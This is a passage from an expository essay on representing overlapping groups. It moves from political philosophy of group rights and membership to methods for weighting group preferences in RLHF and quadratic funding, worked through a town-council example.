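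Kukathas adds that group identity is often political. The Pueblo Indians, who speak several mutually unintelligible languages, united only twice in 300 years, the second time in 1920 to defeat a bill in Congress about their land. Urban Aboriginal Australians may have little in common with those in remote areas. If a state gives rights to certain kinds of group, people will present themselves as that kind of group. Members' interests then depend on the elites who run the group. Kukathas mentions that the Aboriginal political establishment opposed Ngarrindjeri women who disputed some politically sensitive cultural claims.

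The point about fluidity is strongest against permanent arrangements. Mansbridge accepts it and prefers party decisions and voting systems that can change between elections over constitutional quotas. In a later essay, Mansbridge (2023) says the effort put into descriptive representation should vary with the need for it. The charge that leaders neglect some members of their own groups is harder to answer with better design, and is partly a question of fact.

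#### Strolovitch's survey of advocacy organisations

In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), Dara Strolovitch studied American organisations that speak for women, racial minorities and people on low incomes. She surveyed 286 national organisations by telephone in 2000 and interviewed 40 of their officers in person. She asked how active each organisation was on policy issues she had chosen because they affected different parts of its constituency. For a women's organisation, violence against women was an issue that could affect most of its constituents. Affirmative action in higher education mainly concerned a relatively advantaged subgroup, and welfare reform mainly concerned poor women, a disadvantaged subgroup.

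Organisations were substantially less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups than on those affecting advantaged ones. The number of people affected did not explain this, because advantaged subgroups received a good deal of attention even when their issue affected only a minority of constituents. Officers interviewed for the study were sincere in wanting to help their worst-off members, but they tended to describe those members' problems as narrow and better-off members' problems as if everyone shared them.

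Strolovitch's results are strong evidence against assuming that two organisations will cover the people who belong to both constituencies. A poor woman has a women's organisation and an anti-poverty organisation to speak for her, but each may regard her particular problem as the other's business, leaving her less well represented than most people despite having more organisations on her side. The evidence is limited because it comes from one country in 2000, relies on what organisations said about themselves, and depends on Strolovitch's judgment of which subgroup an issue affects. It also doesn't show whether individual voting would have served the same people better, and legislators neglect poor women too.

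Given this finding, a letter from the language association is weak evidence about the ten members who live in the countryside. The town council could ask the association how it consulted those members and what they said, and could also ask them directly.

### Whether a community has interests of its own

A "group right" can be a right that members hold jointly. One resident's wish for a minority-language service is not enough to oblige the town to pay for one, but the wishes of 20 residents together may be. Such a right rests only on individuals' interests. A group right might instead belong to the community as a single body, as a company's right to enforce a contract belongs to the company and not to its shareholders.

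Who holds a right affects whether a community should be counted separately from its members. If 20 people hold the right jointly, a council that has recorded their 20 interests would only repeat them by adding an entry for "the community". If the right belongs to a single body with interests of its own, the council would need to record that body's interests too.

Some groups seem to have minds of their own. Suppose the language association supports any proposal that passes three tests, and its three board members take a separate vote on each test.

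| | Is it accurate? | Is it affordable? | Do speakers want it? | Personal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Oppose |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Oppose |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | Oppose |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oppose |

The proposal passes every test by two votes to one, so the association supports it even though every board member opposes it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use results of this kind to argue that an organisation can be an agent whose attitudes differ from its members'.

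As Collins reports in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, List and Pettit hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures, so they do not conclude that a group agent's interests matter in their own right. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) describes their practical conclusion that group agents should have legal rights, but more limited ones than people have. On this view, the council should treat the association's support as the output of a procedure and not add it to the tally, because that would give weight to an opinion that nobody on the board holds.

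It is harder to explain why people seem to owe things to organisations. In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener imagine someone who grew up happily in an orphanage and later receives a request for help from it. The person seems to owe the orphanage gratitude, even if all the staff have changed. Yet if Goldman Sachs demanded a vote in elections, nobody would think it was entitled to one. Lovett and Riedener explain both reactions by individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action. Respecting this interest means treating organisations as though they could make certain claims, although in the end only their members can.

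That interest is easy to overlook in a survey about services. If the town replaced the language association's volunteer advice line with the assistant, a volunteer who also used the line might get equally good advice but still lose a project she cared about, so she has two separate interests at stake. Lovett and Riedener restrict their argument to organised groups that can form intentions, and they explicitly exclude races, nationalities and genders. Their argument therefore applies to the association but not to minority-language speakers as a group, some of whom may never have joined.

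Collins disputes the usual view, arguing that organised groups have a small number of fundamental rights, by which she means rights whose justification does not refer to the rights or interests of anyone else. She accepts that only sentient beings have such rights, but argues that organised groups acquire something like sentience from their members. Even if she is correct, a right is not an amount of welfare to add to a total. An association might have a claim to honest dealing from the council, but this would not make 20 speakers count as 21. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) argues instead that only individual humans have rights and duties, and that this would be so even if the best social science had to treat organisations as persons.

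#### A language that dies with nobody worse off

The hardest case for the individualist is one in which a community disappears although none of its members loses anything. Suppose all 20 minority-language speakers are bilingual. Each of them would save effort worth 5 units by switching to the majority language for daily business, including the assistant. Each switch costs every other speaker c units, because they have one person fewer to talk to. If everyone switches, each speaker's net gain is

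5 − 19c.

If c is 0.5, each speaker loses 4.5 units overall. Each still gains by switching, whatever the others do, so the language dies even though all 20 would have preferred to keep it. The council will miss this loss if it surveys people only on which language they would use, but it could also ask how they would feel if everyone switched. The losers are 20 individuals, so the council can explain the loss without appealing to a communal interest. An association able to coordinate its members, or a jointly held right to a minority-language service, might prevent it.

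If c is 0.2, each speaker gains 1.2 units. The language still dies, and no speaker is worse off.

Many people would still say that something bad has happened. Before attributing the loss to the community, one should check whether the sum left out any individual's interests. Some speakers may want the language to outlive them, and their grandchildren may wish they could read old family letters. These interests belong to individuals, and including them could turn the gain back into a loss. If nobody present or future minds but something bad has still happened, then either the language has a value regardless of anyone's interests, as some people think a species has, or the community itself has been harmed. The first could be a reason to record and teach the language, but it gives nobody an additional vote. The second requires an entity that can fare badly even when all its members fare well,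 and neither Young's account of groups nor Lovett and Riedener's account of organisations describes such an entity.

Kymlicka says that a minority can suffer injustice even when no member's individual rights have been infringed. Its members may still be worse off in other ways, and they usually are, so his argument does not need the stronger claim that a group can suffer injustice when no member is worse off.

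### Authority over data and models

Indigenous peoples have made some of the clearest collective claims about AI, mostly for control. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands and cultures, which individual consent alone does not achieve.

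Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, faced this question when it built speech recognition for the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It declined to give the recordings to outside technology companies. It shares its work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which the holder looks after the data for the community without owning it.

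Individual consent works poorly here because each recording affects people who did not make it. A company with enough recordings can build a product in the language and sell it back to the speakers, including those who refused to take part. One speaker's refusal barely affects the product, and each speaker who consents exposes the others a little. The decision is worth making together for the same reason as the decision to switch languages. A joint right is enough to explain this. Many Indigenous peoples would go further and say that the authority belongs to the people as a political body, with a history of self-government and treaties older than the state. On this view, the authority need not derive from the combined interests of present members.

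Either way, the claim moves one decision to a different body without giving any member a larger share of a common vote. A Māori citizen may help decide how a community's recordings are used and also vote in national elections. Double counting becomes a risk only if a developer puts the same question, such as how a chatbot should discuss colonial history, to both the community's governing body and a national sample, then adds the results.

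### People whom two communities claim

Collective authority requires a way to decide who belongs. Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat this as a problem in social choice. Each person in a society lists everyone they regard as a member of group J, possibly including themselves, and a rule combines the lists into a single list of members.

Different conditions on how a group's membership is decided lead to very different rules. One set requires the rule to respect unanimous opinions, treat people in symmetrical positions alike, and never exclude someone because they gained support. It also requires that the group not be empty if anyone claims to belong, and that it not include the whole society if anyone denies belonging. Adding a limit on how far opinions about one person can affect another's membership leaves only self-definition, under which people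 are members if they say they are. Majority voting violates the requirement that the group not be empty when someone claims to belong, since it leaves the group empty if only one person claims membership and nobody else agrees.

Suppose instead that every list, including the final one, must include someone and leave someone out, that unanimous opinions prevail, and that each person's membership depends only on what people think about that person. With three or more people, the only rule that meets these conditions is to let one individual's list decide. Kasher and Rubinstein also give conditions for a third rule, under which a fixed set of people decides by agreement.

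Self-definition suits a survey in which membership brings no reward, but if membership brings power, outsiders have a reason to claim it. If 25 majority-language speakers in the town declared themselves minority-language speakers, they would outnumber the original 20 and could decide what "the community" wanted. Letting elders or a registrar decide who belongs prevents this, but it gives them power over people's lives. In Boston Review, Janet Halley discusses a tribal membership rule that rewards marriage within the tribe and penalises marriage outside it. A woman under such a rule is free to marry whom she likes, but Halley observes that she is choosing between reward and punishment.

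The ten rural minority-language speakers clearly qualify for both the rural association and the language association, and both associations may claim to speak for them. Suppose the rural association asks for longer helpline hours and the language association asks for a second interpreter at the town hall. Neither has asked for the phone interpreter that the ten need. Young's proposal for representation within groups would help by giving the ten a voice in each association.

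It would also give them two chances to be heard where others have one. Mansbridge's distinction between deliberation and aggregation suggests when this is a problem. While the council is still working out what people need, hearing about the phone interpreter twice does little harm and makes the council less likely to overlook it. When the council counts support, it should count each of the ten once. The two stages are never perfectly separate, since people who speak more can influence how others vote, and Mansbridge notes that almost all democratic assemblies both deliberate and aggregate.

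She also favours cumulative voting, in which everyone has the same number of votes and may divide them among candidates or give several to one. A rural minority-language speaker with five votes could give three to a candidate from the language association and two to a rural candidate. A neighbour with the same memberships might do the reverse, or instead support someone who shares her religion. Nobody has to decide which community either of them really belongs to. One weakness, which Mansbridge saw in Illinois, is that the main parties often nominated only three candidates between them for three seats.

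Members also need a way to disagree with whoever speaks for them. The eight who opposed the dialect could ask the association to report the split, and a council that cared about accuracy would require it. They could also leave, but this is sometimes difficult. Kukathas points out that children do not choose their communities, and that adults from remote ones may lack the skills to live elsewhere. Kymlicka argues that liberal principles forbid such communities to restrict their members' basic liberties, yet he opposes forcing national minorities to comply except in extreme cases such as slavery or genocide. Kukathas replies that the principles then have little practical effect.

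A town council or an AI developer has an easier task than a state dealing with a self-governing people, because it controls its own consultation. It can let people answer for themselves even when an association has answered for them, keep their answers from the association's leaders, and use those answers in place of the association's figure wherever it has them. It should also avoid making a service depend on membership. If residents can get an interpreter only through the language association, they will stay in it because they need one, so the size of its membership is very weak evidence of how many agree with its letter.

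## Rules that assign weights to named groups

Suppose the town council borrows an assistant from each of three companies and lets every resident try all three. It then counts the satisfied residents in each cell.

| Cell | Residents | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority language | 60 | 54 (90%) | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| Rural, majority language | 20 | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
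| Urban, minority language | 10 | 3 (30%) | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Rural, minority language | 10 | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| Average, cells weighted by size | | 71% | 56% | 49% |
| Average, cells weighted equally | | 50% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Worst cell | | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Assistant A ranks first if cells are weighted by size, B if they are weighted equally, and C if each assistant is judged by its worst-served cell. The last rule can reduce the total number of people satisfied. Choosing C over B satisfies one more rural minority-language speaker but eight fewer other people.

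Developers who train a model on preferences from named groups face the same choice, and overlap between the groups makes it harder.

### What an average over groups measures

Weighting cells by size gives the same result as counting residents one by one. Wu and Bodhwani write the general formula as

P(y) = Σ w_g × P(y | g),

where P(y | g) is the share of group g that gives answer y, and w_g is the group's share of the population. They note that it holds only if the groups form a partition and all the figures describe the same population.

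The telephone advice line shows what goes wrong otherwise. Of the 100 residents, 40 would use it, including 14 of the 30 rural residents, 10 of the 20 minority-language speakers, and 24 of the 60 urban majority-language speakers. These three groups cover the whole town, but weighting them by size gives

0.3 × 14/30 + 0.2 × 10/20 + 0.6 × 24/60 = 0.48.

The answer is too high because eight rural minority-language speakers who would use the line are counted twice. The weights also add up to 1.1, but dividing by 1.1 only lowers the figure to 43.6%, since the ten people in the overlap still count double. Subtracting the overlap gives the right answer, 40%, but the council needs separate results for rural minority-language speakers to do that.

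Even with a partition, size weighting does not always give a group influence in proportion to its size. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal for programming self-driving cars. It built on the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people chose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The proposal was to describe each person's priorities as a list of numbers, or vector, and let the car follow the average vector.

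Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups whose members agree among themselves, and count only the cases on which the groups disagree. Let α be the minority's share of the population, φ the angle between the groups' vectors, and ψ the angle between the average and the majority's vector. If every vector has the same length and cases arise evenly in all directions, the minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases, where

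tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a minority of 20%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups' vectors | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 19.6% |
| 90° | 15.6% |
| 150° | 6.0% |

The more the groups disagree, the more their vectors cancel out, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction. The minority still does better than it would if people voted on each case, because it would lose every vote. But Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence by misreporting its own priorities. In any stable outcome where each group reports one fixed vector and neither gains by changing it, the majority wins every disputed case.

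*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. In a test with controlled preference data, standard RLHF, which averages preferences, served minority preference groups systematically worse. The paper recommends preserving the differences between groups' preferences when training the reward model, because corrections after deployment leave the cause in place.

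### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model in effect learns a weighted average of all groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback data. That share can differ a good deal from the group's share of the population.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how badly the resulting model serves a group. The limit is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's weight in the mixture and ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of the other groups. If two groups have the same ε, the limit is 1.8 times as high for one with 10% of the weight as for one with 50%. They call this an impossibility result, though it applies only to groups whose ε is above zero.

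They illustrated it with film reviews and GPT-2, an early language model. Most simulated raters cared only that the text was positive, while a minority cared only that it was short. A model trained on everyone's combined preferences wrote very positive text but did not keep it short, though short, positive text would have satisfied both groups.

To remedy this, they learned a separate reward model for each group and then trained the language model to raise the lowest group's score. They took this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person or group fares. Their method sorts raters into groups by how they answered, so nobody needs to label them.

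Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursued a similar aim without separate reward models. Let L_g be the model's loss for group g, which measures how poorly the model fits that group's choices. They look for the model that minimises

the largest value of Σ α_g L_g, over all weights α_g that are at least zero and sum to one.

The largest value comes from putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is a worst-off rule. In practice the weights move gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model. Because it draws less often from small groups, it multiplies their losses, so each loss from a group that supplies a tenth of the data counts ten times.

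Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups on survey data from several countries. They acknowledge that the objective may be too cautious and may lower average performance. They also explore a compromise between the worst case and the average.

A worst-off rule also depends only on how high a group's loss is, not on whether anything could reduce it. Suppose no model can get one group's loss below 0.6, while another group's could fall to 0.2. Once the first group is at 0.6, the rule rates a loss of 0.2 and a loss of 0.6 for the second group as equally good.

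Ramesh and colleagues allow different groups to answer the same prompts, but each comparison has only one group label. They do not specify which label to use when the person making the comparison belongs to two groups.

### Why the choice of groups changes who is worst off

The council could apply a worst-off rule to the four overlapping groups (urban, rural, majority-language and minority-language residents) instead of the four cells, and would then choose Assistant B. B's lowest satisfaction rate is 55%, among majority-language speakers. The lowest rates for C and A are 45% and 25%, both among minority-language speakers. But B satisfies only 30% of rural minority-language speakers. This doesn't show up in the group rates because B does very well for urban minority-language speakers and fairly well for rural majority-language speakers.

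Applying the rule to cells avoids this. A broader group's rate is an average of its cells' rates, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. C satisfies at least 40% of every cell, so it also satisfies at least 40% of each of the 15 groups that the four cells can form, including "everyone who is rural or speaks the minority language". The council does not have to list these groups or decide which matter. Each person is in just one cell, so someone who belongs to several groups gains no extra weight.

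The guarantee is only a minimum and covers only groups that the chosen attributes can define. For example, if all of C's dissatisfied users were blind, the four cells would not show it.

Small cells are also difficult to measure. If an assistant really satisfies half of the people in every cell, a survey of ten people in a cell will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and a survey of 60 by about six. The cell that looks worst off will often be a small one with an unlucky sample, so a worst-off rule would redesign the assistant in response to sampling error.

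*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses a similar weakness in the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. It builds on the observation that groups with different preferences often share underlying values. The method learns these common traits from all the groups together and uses each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. If the groups have nothing in common, it reduces to the original method. Sharing has the same drawback as partial pooling for small groups with unusual preferences.

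### Between the average and the worst case

Newer methods often look for a compromise. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a family of rules known as weighted p-means. If group g has weight w_g and score r_g, and the weights sum to one, the overall score is

(Σ w_g × r_g^p)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low scores matter more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. With equal weights for the four cells, assistant B beats C by 60 to 47.5 when p is 1 and by 51 to 47 when p is −1. When p is −2, C is very slightly ahead. The right p depends on how much priority the worst-off should have, which the satisfaction data can't determine.

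Shapira and colleagues suggest preparing a small portfolio of models so that, for any rule in the family, at least one model is close to the best available. Decision-makers could then compare actual models without first agreeing on a value of p. *Projection Optimization* (2025) reduces the computation such rules require by breaking it into a series of ordinary weighted averages. It assumes that groups agree on how well an answer meets each objective and differ only in how much they care about each one. For example, rural and urban residents might agree about which answer is shorter but disagree about whether brevity matters. The assumption fails when groups disagree about the objective itself, such as what counts as respectful.

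Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, adjust the weights during training. In their set-up, each group keeps its own data and sends the developer only scores for the model's answers. The developer keeps a running average h of each group's past scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the group's weight in proportion to

exp((1 − h) / 0.1).

A group with an average score of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with an average of 0.8, but no group's weight falls to zero. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method is close to a plain average.

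Srewa and colleagues tested this on survey questions from many countries and from the United States. Their method raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. In most of the tests, it also served that group better than a rule based only on the worst-off group's score. They suggest that such a rule discards useful scores from the other groups and can stall once the worst-off group improves. In one of the exceptions, where a model ranked answers to the American questions, the worst-off rule gave that group a slightly better score (0.294 against 0.285), but the average across all groups was lower (0.434 against 0.499).

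The evidence is limited because the models were small and the questions were multiple-choice. The groups' scores also came from a model that predicted how each group would answer, not directly from the groups' members.

The American groups overlap, but each counts as a separate participant. Srewa and colleagues plot results for eight of them: Protestants, conservatives, men, people with incomes of at least $100,000, Southerners, White people, people who did not finish high school, and Republicans. A conservative White Protestant man who lives in the South, votes Republican and earns $150,000 belongs to seven of these groups. A Black Democratic woman from Chicago with a degree and an average income may belong to none. If a developer trained on these eight groups with equal weights, the man's survey answers would help set seven targets, while the woman's might not help set any. Adding up memberships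 distorted the town's vote in the same way, and adjusting the groups' weights during training does not correct the distortion.

### A method designed for overlapping groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with the problem that groups overlap. A developer can train separately for each group if no one belongs to more than one. But a rural speaker of a minority language belongs to two groups and can receive only one answer. Training separately for each combination of group memberships would solve this, but with many overlapping groups, most combinations would have very little data.

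The algorithm keeps one "specialist" for each named group. A specialist is a set of probabilities for giving each candidate answer to a prompt. Each user receives a weighted mixture of the specialists for all the groups they belong to. When a user compares two answers, the algorithm updates the specialists for all of that user's groups, so a single comparison by a rural minority-language speaker updates both the rural and the minority-language specialists.

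Brodkey and colleagues prove that, for all named groups at once, each group's members will on average not much prefer any fixed mixture of answers to what the algorithm gives them. The margin of error is roughly proportional to 1/√(Tp), where T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of the population. The margin grows only slowly as more groups are added. The council could therefore list rural minority-language speakers as a separate group, although their margin of error would be about 1.7 times that of rural residents, who are three times as numerous.

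They also set a limit on each group's distortion, which here means the benefit of the best fixed mixture for that group divided by the benefit its members actually get. With enough data, the limit approaches

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. It may seem odd that more reliable choices give a weaker guarantee. The reason is that somebody who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether it is slightly better or much better, and so reveals nothing about how much is at stake. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the developer's constraints allow it, the limit for that group falls towards 1.

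In one test, Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups, which were everyone plus groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The new algorithm saw one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. Its distortion for the worst-served group, where lower is better, averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that treats everyone alike and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. The standard method raised the average benefit but left several groups worse off than random choice would have. In a second test, a language model posed as different kinds of people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The new algorithm scored 1.07 and the standard method 1.36. Random choice scored 1.74, much worse than in the coffee test, partly because two of the six answers were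 wrong.

This method does not add the groups' results together, so overlap does not inflate a total. But someone in two named groups still influences the answers that more of their neighbours receive. An unnamed group has no guarantee, so the council can protect rural minority-language speakers only by listing them as a separate group.

The method also requires the assistant to know which groups a user belongs to and to be free to treat users differently. The council could use it to decide how long answers should be, but not to choose among the three companies, since the whole town would get the same assistant.

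### Why accurate prediction does not settle fair weight

Testing which weights best reproduce public opinion might help identify the right ones. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. Its method predicts how a country's people will answer a survey question without using any earlier survey answers. It divides the population into cells by age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant. A language model then writes several viewpoints for each cell and estimates how a person with each viewpoint would answer. The method averages these estimates within each cell, then across cells.

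For the last step, they tried weighting cells by size, weighting them equally, and an "inverse" rule that gives smaller cells slightly more weight. They compared the predictions with real survey results for 28,763 combinations of country and question. The table shows the average distance between prediction and survey, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model | Weighted by size | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
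|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did best with every model, but only by 0.5% to 2.9%. The results barely changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the test, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With many cells, the inverse rule gives almost the same weights as equal weighting. In their example for Belgium, which has 29 cells, the largest cell gets 11.7% of the weight under the size rule, 3.4% under equal weights and 3.2% under the inverse rule.

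The comparison tests size weighting only imperfectly, because Wu and colleagues estimated the size of each cell by multiplying the population shares of its individual attributes. This assumes that the attributes are unrelated. In the town, it would give rural minority-language speakers a share of 6% instead of 10%. A language model then removed combinations that it classified as implausible. In the Belgian example, the remaining cells include Muslims with a secondary education or less, but none with higher education. The filter can exclude real minority intersections, as Wu and colleagues warn, and a weighting rule cannot restore them.

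A survey that counts respondents equally measures the size-weighted average across cells, so weighting by size would match the survey exactly if the cell sizes and the predictions for each cell were correct. Equal weights can do better than size weights only by offsetting other errors. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for cells with more weight. Suppose half of everyone supports a proposal, but the model predicts 70% support in a cell with 80% of the population and 50% in the other cell. Weighting by size gives 66%, and equal weights give 60%, which is closer. The model's error is a reason to give the large cell less weight in this prediction, but not to give its members less say.

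The best weights for predicting a survey's results depend on whom it included. If it had left out minority-language speakers, the most accurate weight for them would be zero. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule, and that their method should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

### Dividing one person's weight among groups

A council that wants to keep overlapping groups can give each person one unit of weight, divided among the groups they belong to. For the advice line, each of the ten rural minority-language speakers would count as half a person in each of their two groups. The number of people who would use the line is then 10 in the rural group (6 + 8/2), 6 in the minority-language group (2 + 8/2) and 24 among urban majority-language speakers, which adds up to the correct total of 40.

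This always works because each person's parts sum to one. For the same reason, though, adding up the split votes gives exactly the same result as ignoring groups. For groups to make a difference, the council has to transform each group's total, such as by taking its square root, before adding the totals together.

Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding, which Miller and colleagues designed for the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, assigns weights to named groups. It modifies ordinary quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the sum. The project's subsidy is that result minus the donations. If the subsidies for all the projects exceed the money available, the platform scales them down.

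Suppose three people each give 4 units to a project. One belongs only to the rural association, one only to the language association, and one to both. The square roots of their contributions add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and 6 squared is 36. Subtracting the 12 units they gave leaves a subsidy of 24. Each of the three pairs of donors generates 8 of those units, regardless of which groups the donors belong to.

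The new rule pairs groups instead of individuals. For a pair of groups g and h, it leaves out everyone who belongs to both. Write c_i for person i's donation and w_ig for the part of their weight that belongs to group g. The pair contributes

√[(Σ w_ig × c_i, over people in g but not h) × (Σ w_jh × c_j, over people in h but not g)],

and the subsidy adds this up over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. In the example, only the first donor is in the rural association alone, and only the second is in the language association alone. Each has a full unit of weight in their one group, so the pair contributes √(4 × 4) = 4, and counting it in both orders gives a subsidy of 8. The donor who belongs to both associations adds nothing, although the project still receives their 4 units.

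#### How overlap affects a donor's influence

Split weights combined with the pairing rule can leave members of several groups with too little influence. Suppose a fourth person, who belongs only to a sports club, also gives 4 units. The donor in both associations now adds 3.6 units to the subsidy, because their support can be paired with that of the sports club. If they had belonged only to the rural association, they would have added 6.6, so joining a second association reduced their influence by almost half.

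The effect is more serious for interests found only at an intersection. Suppose the ten rural minority-language speakers each give 4 units towards the phone interpreter. The ordinary rule would provide a subsidy of 360. If the council instead uses the new rule with four groups (urban, rural, majority-language and minority-language residents) and splits each person's weight equally between their two, the subsidy is zero. Every donor in the rural group is also in the minority-language group, so that pair of groups adds nothing, and nobody in the other two groups has donated. If one urban majority-language speaker also gave 4 units, the subsidy would rise to about 51.

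The rule is meant to reward agreement between people with different connections, and it would apply just as strictly to a project that only urban majority-language speakers supported. That may be sensible for choosing projects with broad appeal, but it is a poor way to find or fund a service that only one small cell needs.

#### How Gitcoin chose the groups

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other public goods, had trouble finding out which groups its donors belonged to. Miller and colleagues report that Gitcoin first looked at public records of event attendance and membership of online organisations, but only about 20% of donors had such records.

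Gitcoin then inferred groups from the donations. It describes an early version, Cluster-Match, that put all donors who supported the same set of projects under one square root. If four colleagues each give $1 to the same project and nothing else, the ordinary rule gives the project $16 in total. Cluster-Match treats them as a single donor of $4, so the project gets $4 and no subsidy. Gitcoin also cites an earlier proposal by Vitalik Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, to apply discounts to pairs of donors.

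Cluster-Match formed a partition, since each donor had just one list of projects. That made it easy to cheat. Miller and colleagues explain that colluding donors could each give a small amount to a different set of other projects and so appear unconnected.

Another early design allowed groups to overlap and took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had ties to the other group in a pair. It had stronger mathematical guarantees against large groups. But the groups overlapped so much in practice that the discount applied to almost every donation, and the projects received nearly equal subsidies. People on the platform worried that good projects no longer stood out.

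The final version treats the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives three quarters of their money to one project and a quarter to another has weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

#### What happened on the platform

After the new rule was introduced in late 2023, the managers of 32 of Gitcoin's next 38 funding rounds chose it or a blend of it with the old rule. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the roughly $4.5 million distributed across all 38. The managers could have kept the old rule, so their choices are good evidence that they found the new one useful, but the figures do not measure donors' opinions of it.

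Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteer round managers, none of whom Gitcoin employed. Six said that ordinary quadratic funding rewarded popularity too much, and all eight thought the new rule distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a small donation no longer always attracted a large subsidy. The sample is small, and one of the paper's authors worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the rule.

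One manager complained that the rule penalises independent agreement. If many donors study the projects separately and all choose the same ones, the rule treats them as a group and reduces their subsidy. This happens because the rule infers groups from donations, which look the same whether people coordinated or reached the same conclusion independently. Basing groups on something other than the choice itself, such as where people live, would avoid that mistake, but the rule would then also discount neighbours who had never spoken to one another.

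Miller and colleagues used simulations to test whether the rule increases total welfare. They created 25 donors who cared about one another to varying degrees, and calculated how much each would give to a single project. The new rule came at least as close as the ordinary one to the best possible level of funding, even when the donors' sympathies were unrelated to their groups. However, the donors formed five separate groups of five, so the simulations provide no evidence about how the rule treats people with overlapping memberships.

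Miller and colleagues suggest using the same approach for voting. In quadratic voting, people spend credits from a budget on issues they care about, and the number of votes they cast is the square root of the credits they spend. The town could use it to choose principles for its assistant. If the three members of the rural and language associations each spent 4 credits on one principle, the principle would receive 6 votes under the ordinary rule, 2 from each person. Miller and colleagues' version would take the square root of what their funding rule awards, 12 plus 8, giving about 4.5 votes. Without the resident who belongs to both associations, the total would be 4, so that resident adds about half a vote. Removing either of the others would lower the total by about 1.6 votes. A council that wanted all three to have an equal say could not use this version, even though each person's membership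 weights sum to one.

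## Rules that protect any like-minded group without naming it

A council can let groups form from the votes instead of naming groups and assigning people to them. Each resident has one ballot, and any large enough set of residents who agree on something gets a guarantee.

Suppose residents have proposed 50 principles for the town's assistant. Everyone approves as many as they like, and the council adopts the ten with the most approvals. If the 60 urban majority-language speakers all approve the same ten, the other 40 residents may get none of the principles they approved. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, found this weakness in Polis, an online platform where participants post comments and vote on one another's. One of its summaries lists the comments with the most support. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another,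 that list contains only the first set.

### The guarantee and its threshold

Justified representation is a minimum standard for such lists. When n people choose k items and a group of at least n/k of them all approve the same item, at least one member of that group must approve something on the chosen list.

If the council chooses ten principles, n/k is 10. If the ten rural minority-language speakers all approve the phone interpreter, the council must adopt something that at least one of them approves. With five principles, n/k is 20, and the ten have no claim unless ten other people also approve the interpreter. Nobody has to record where the ten live or what they speak, because the standard applies to every large enough group whose members agree, including groups that nobody has thought of.

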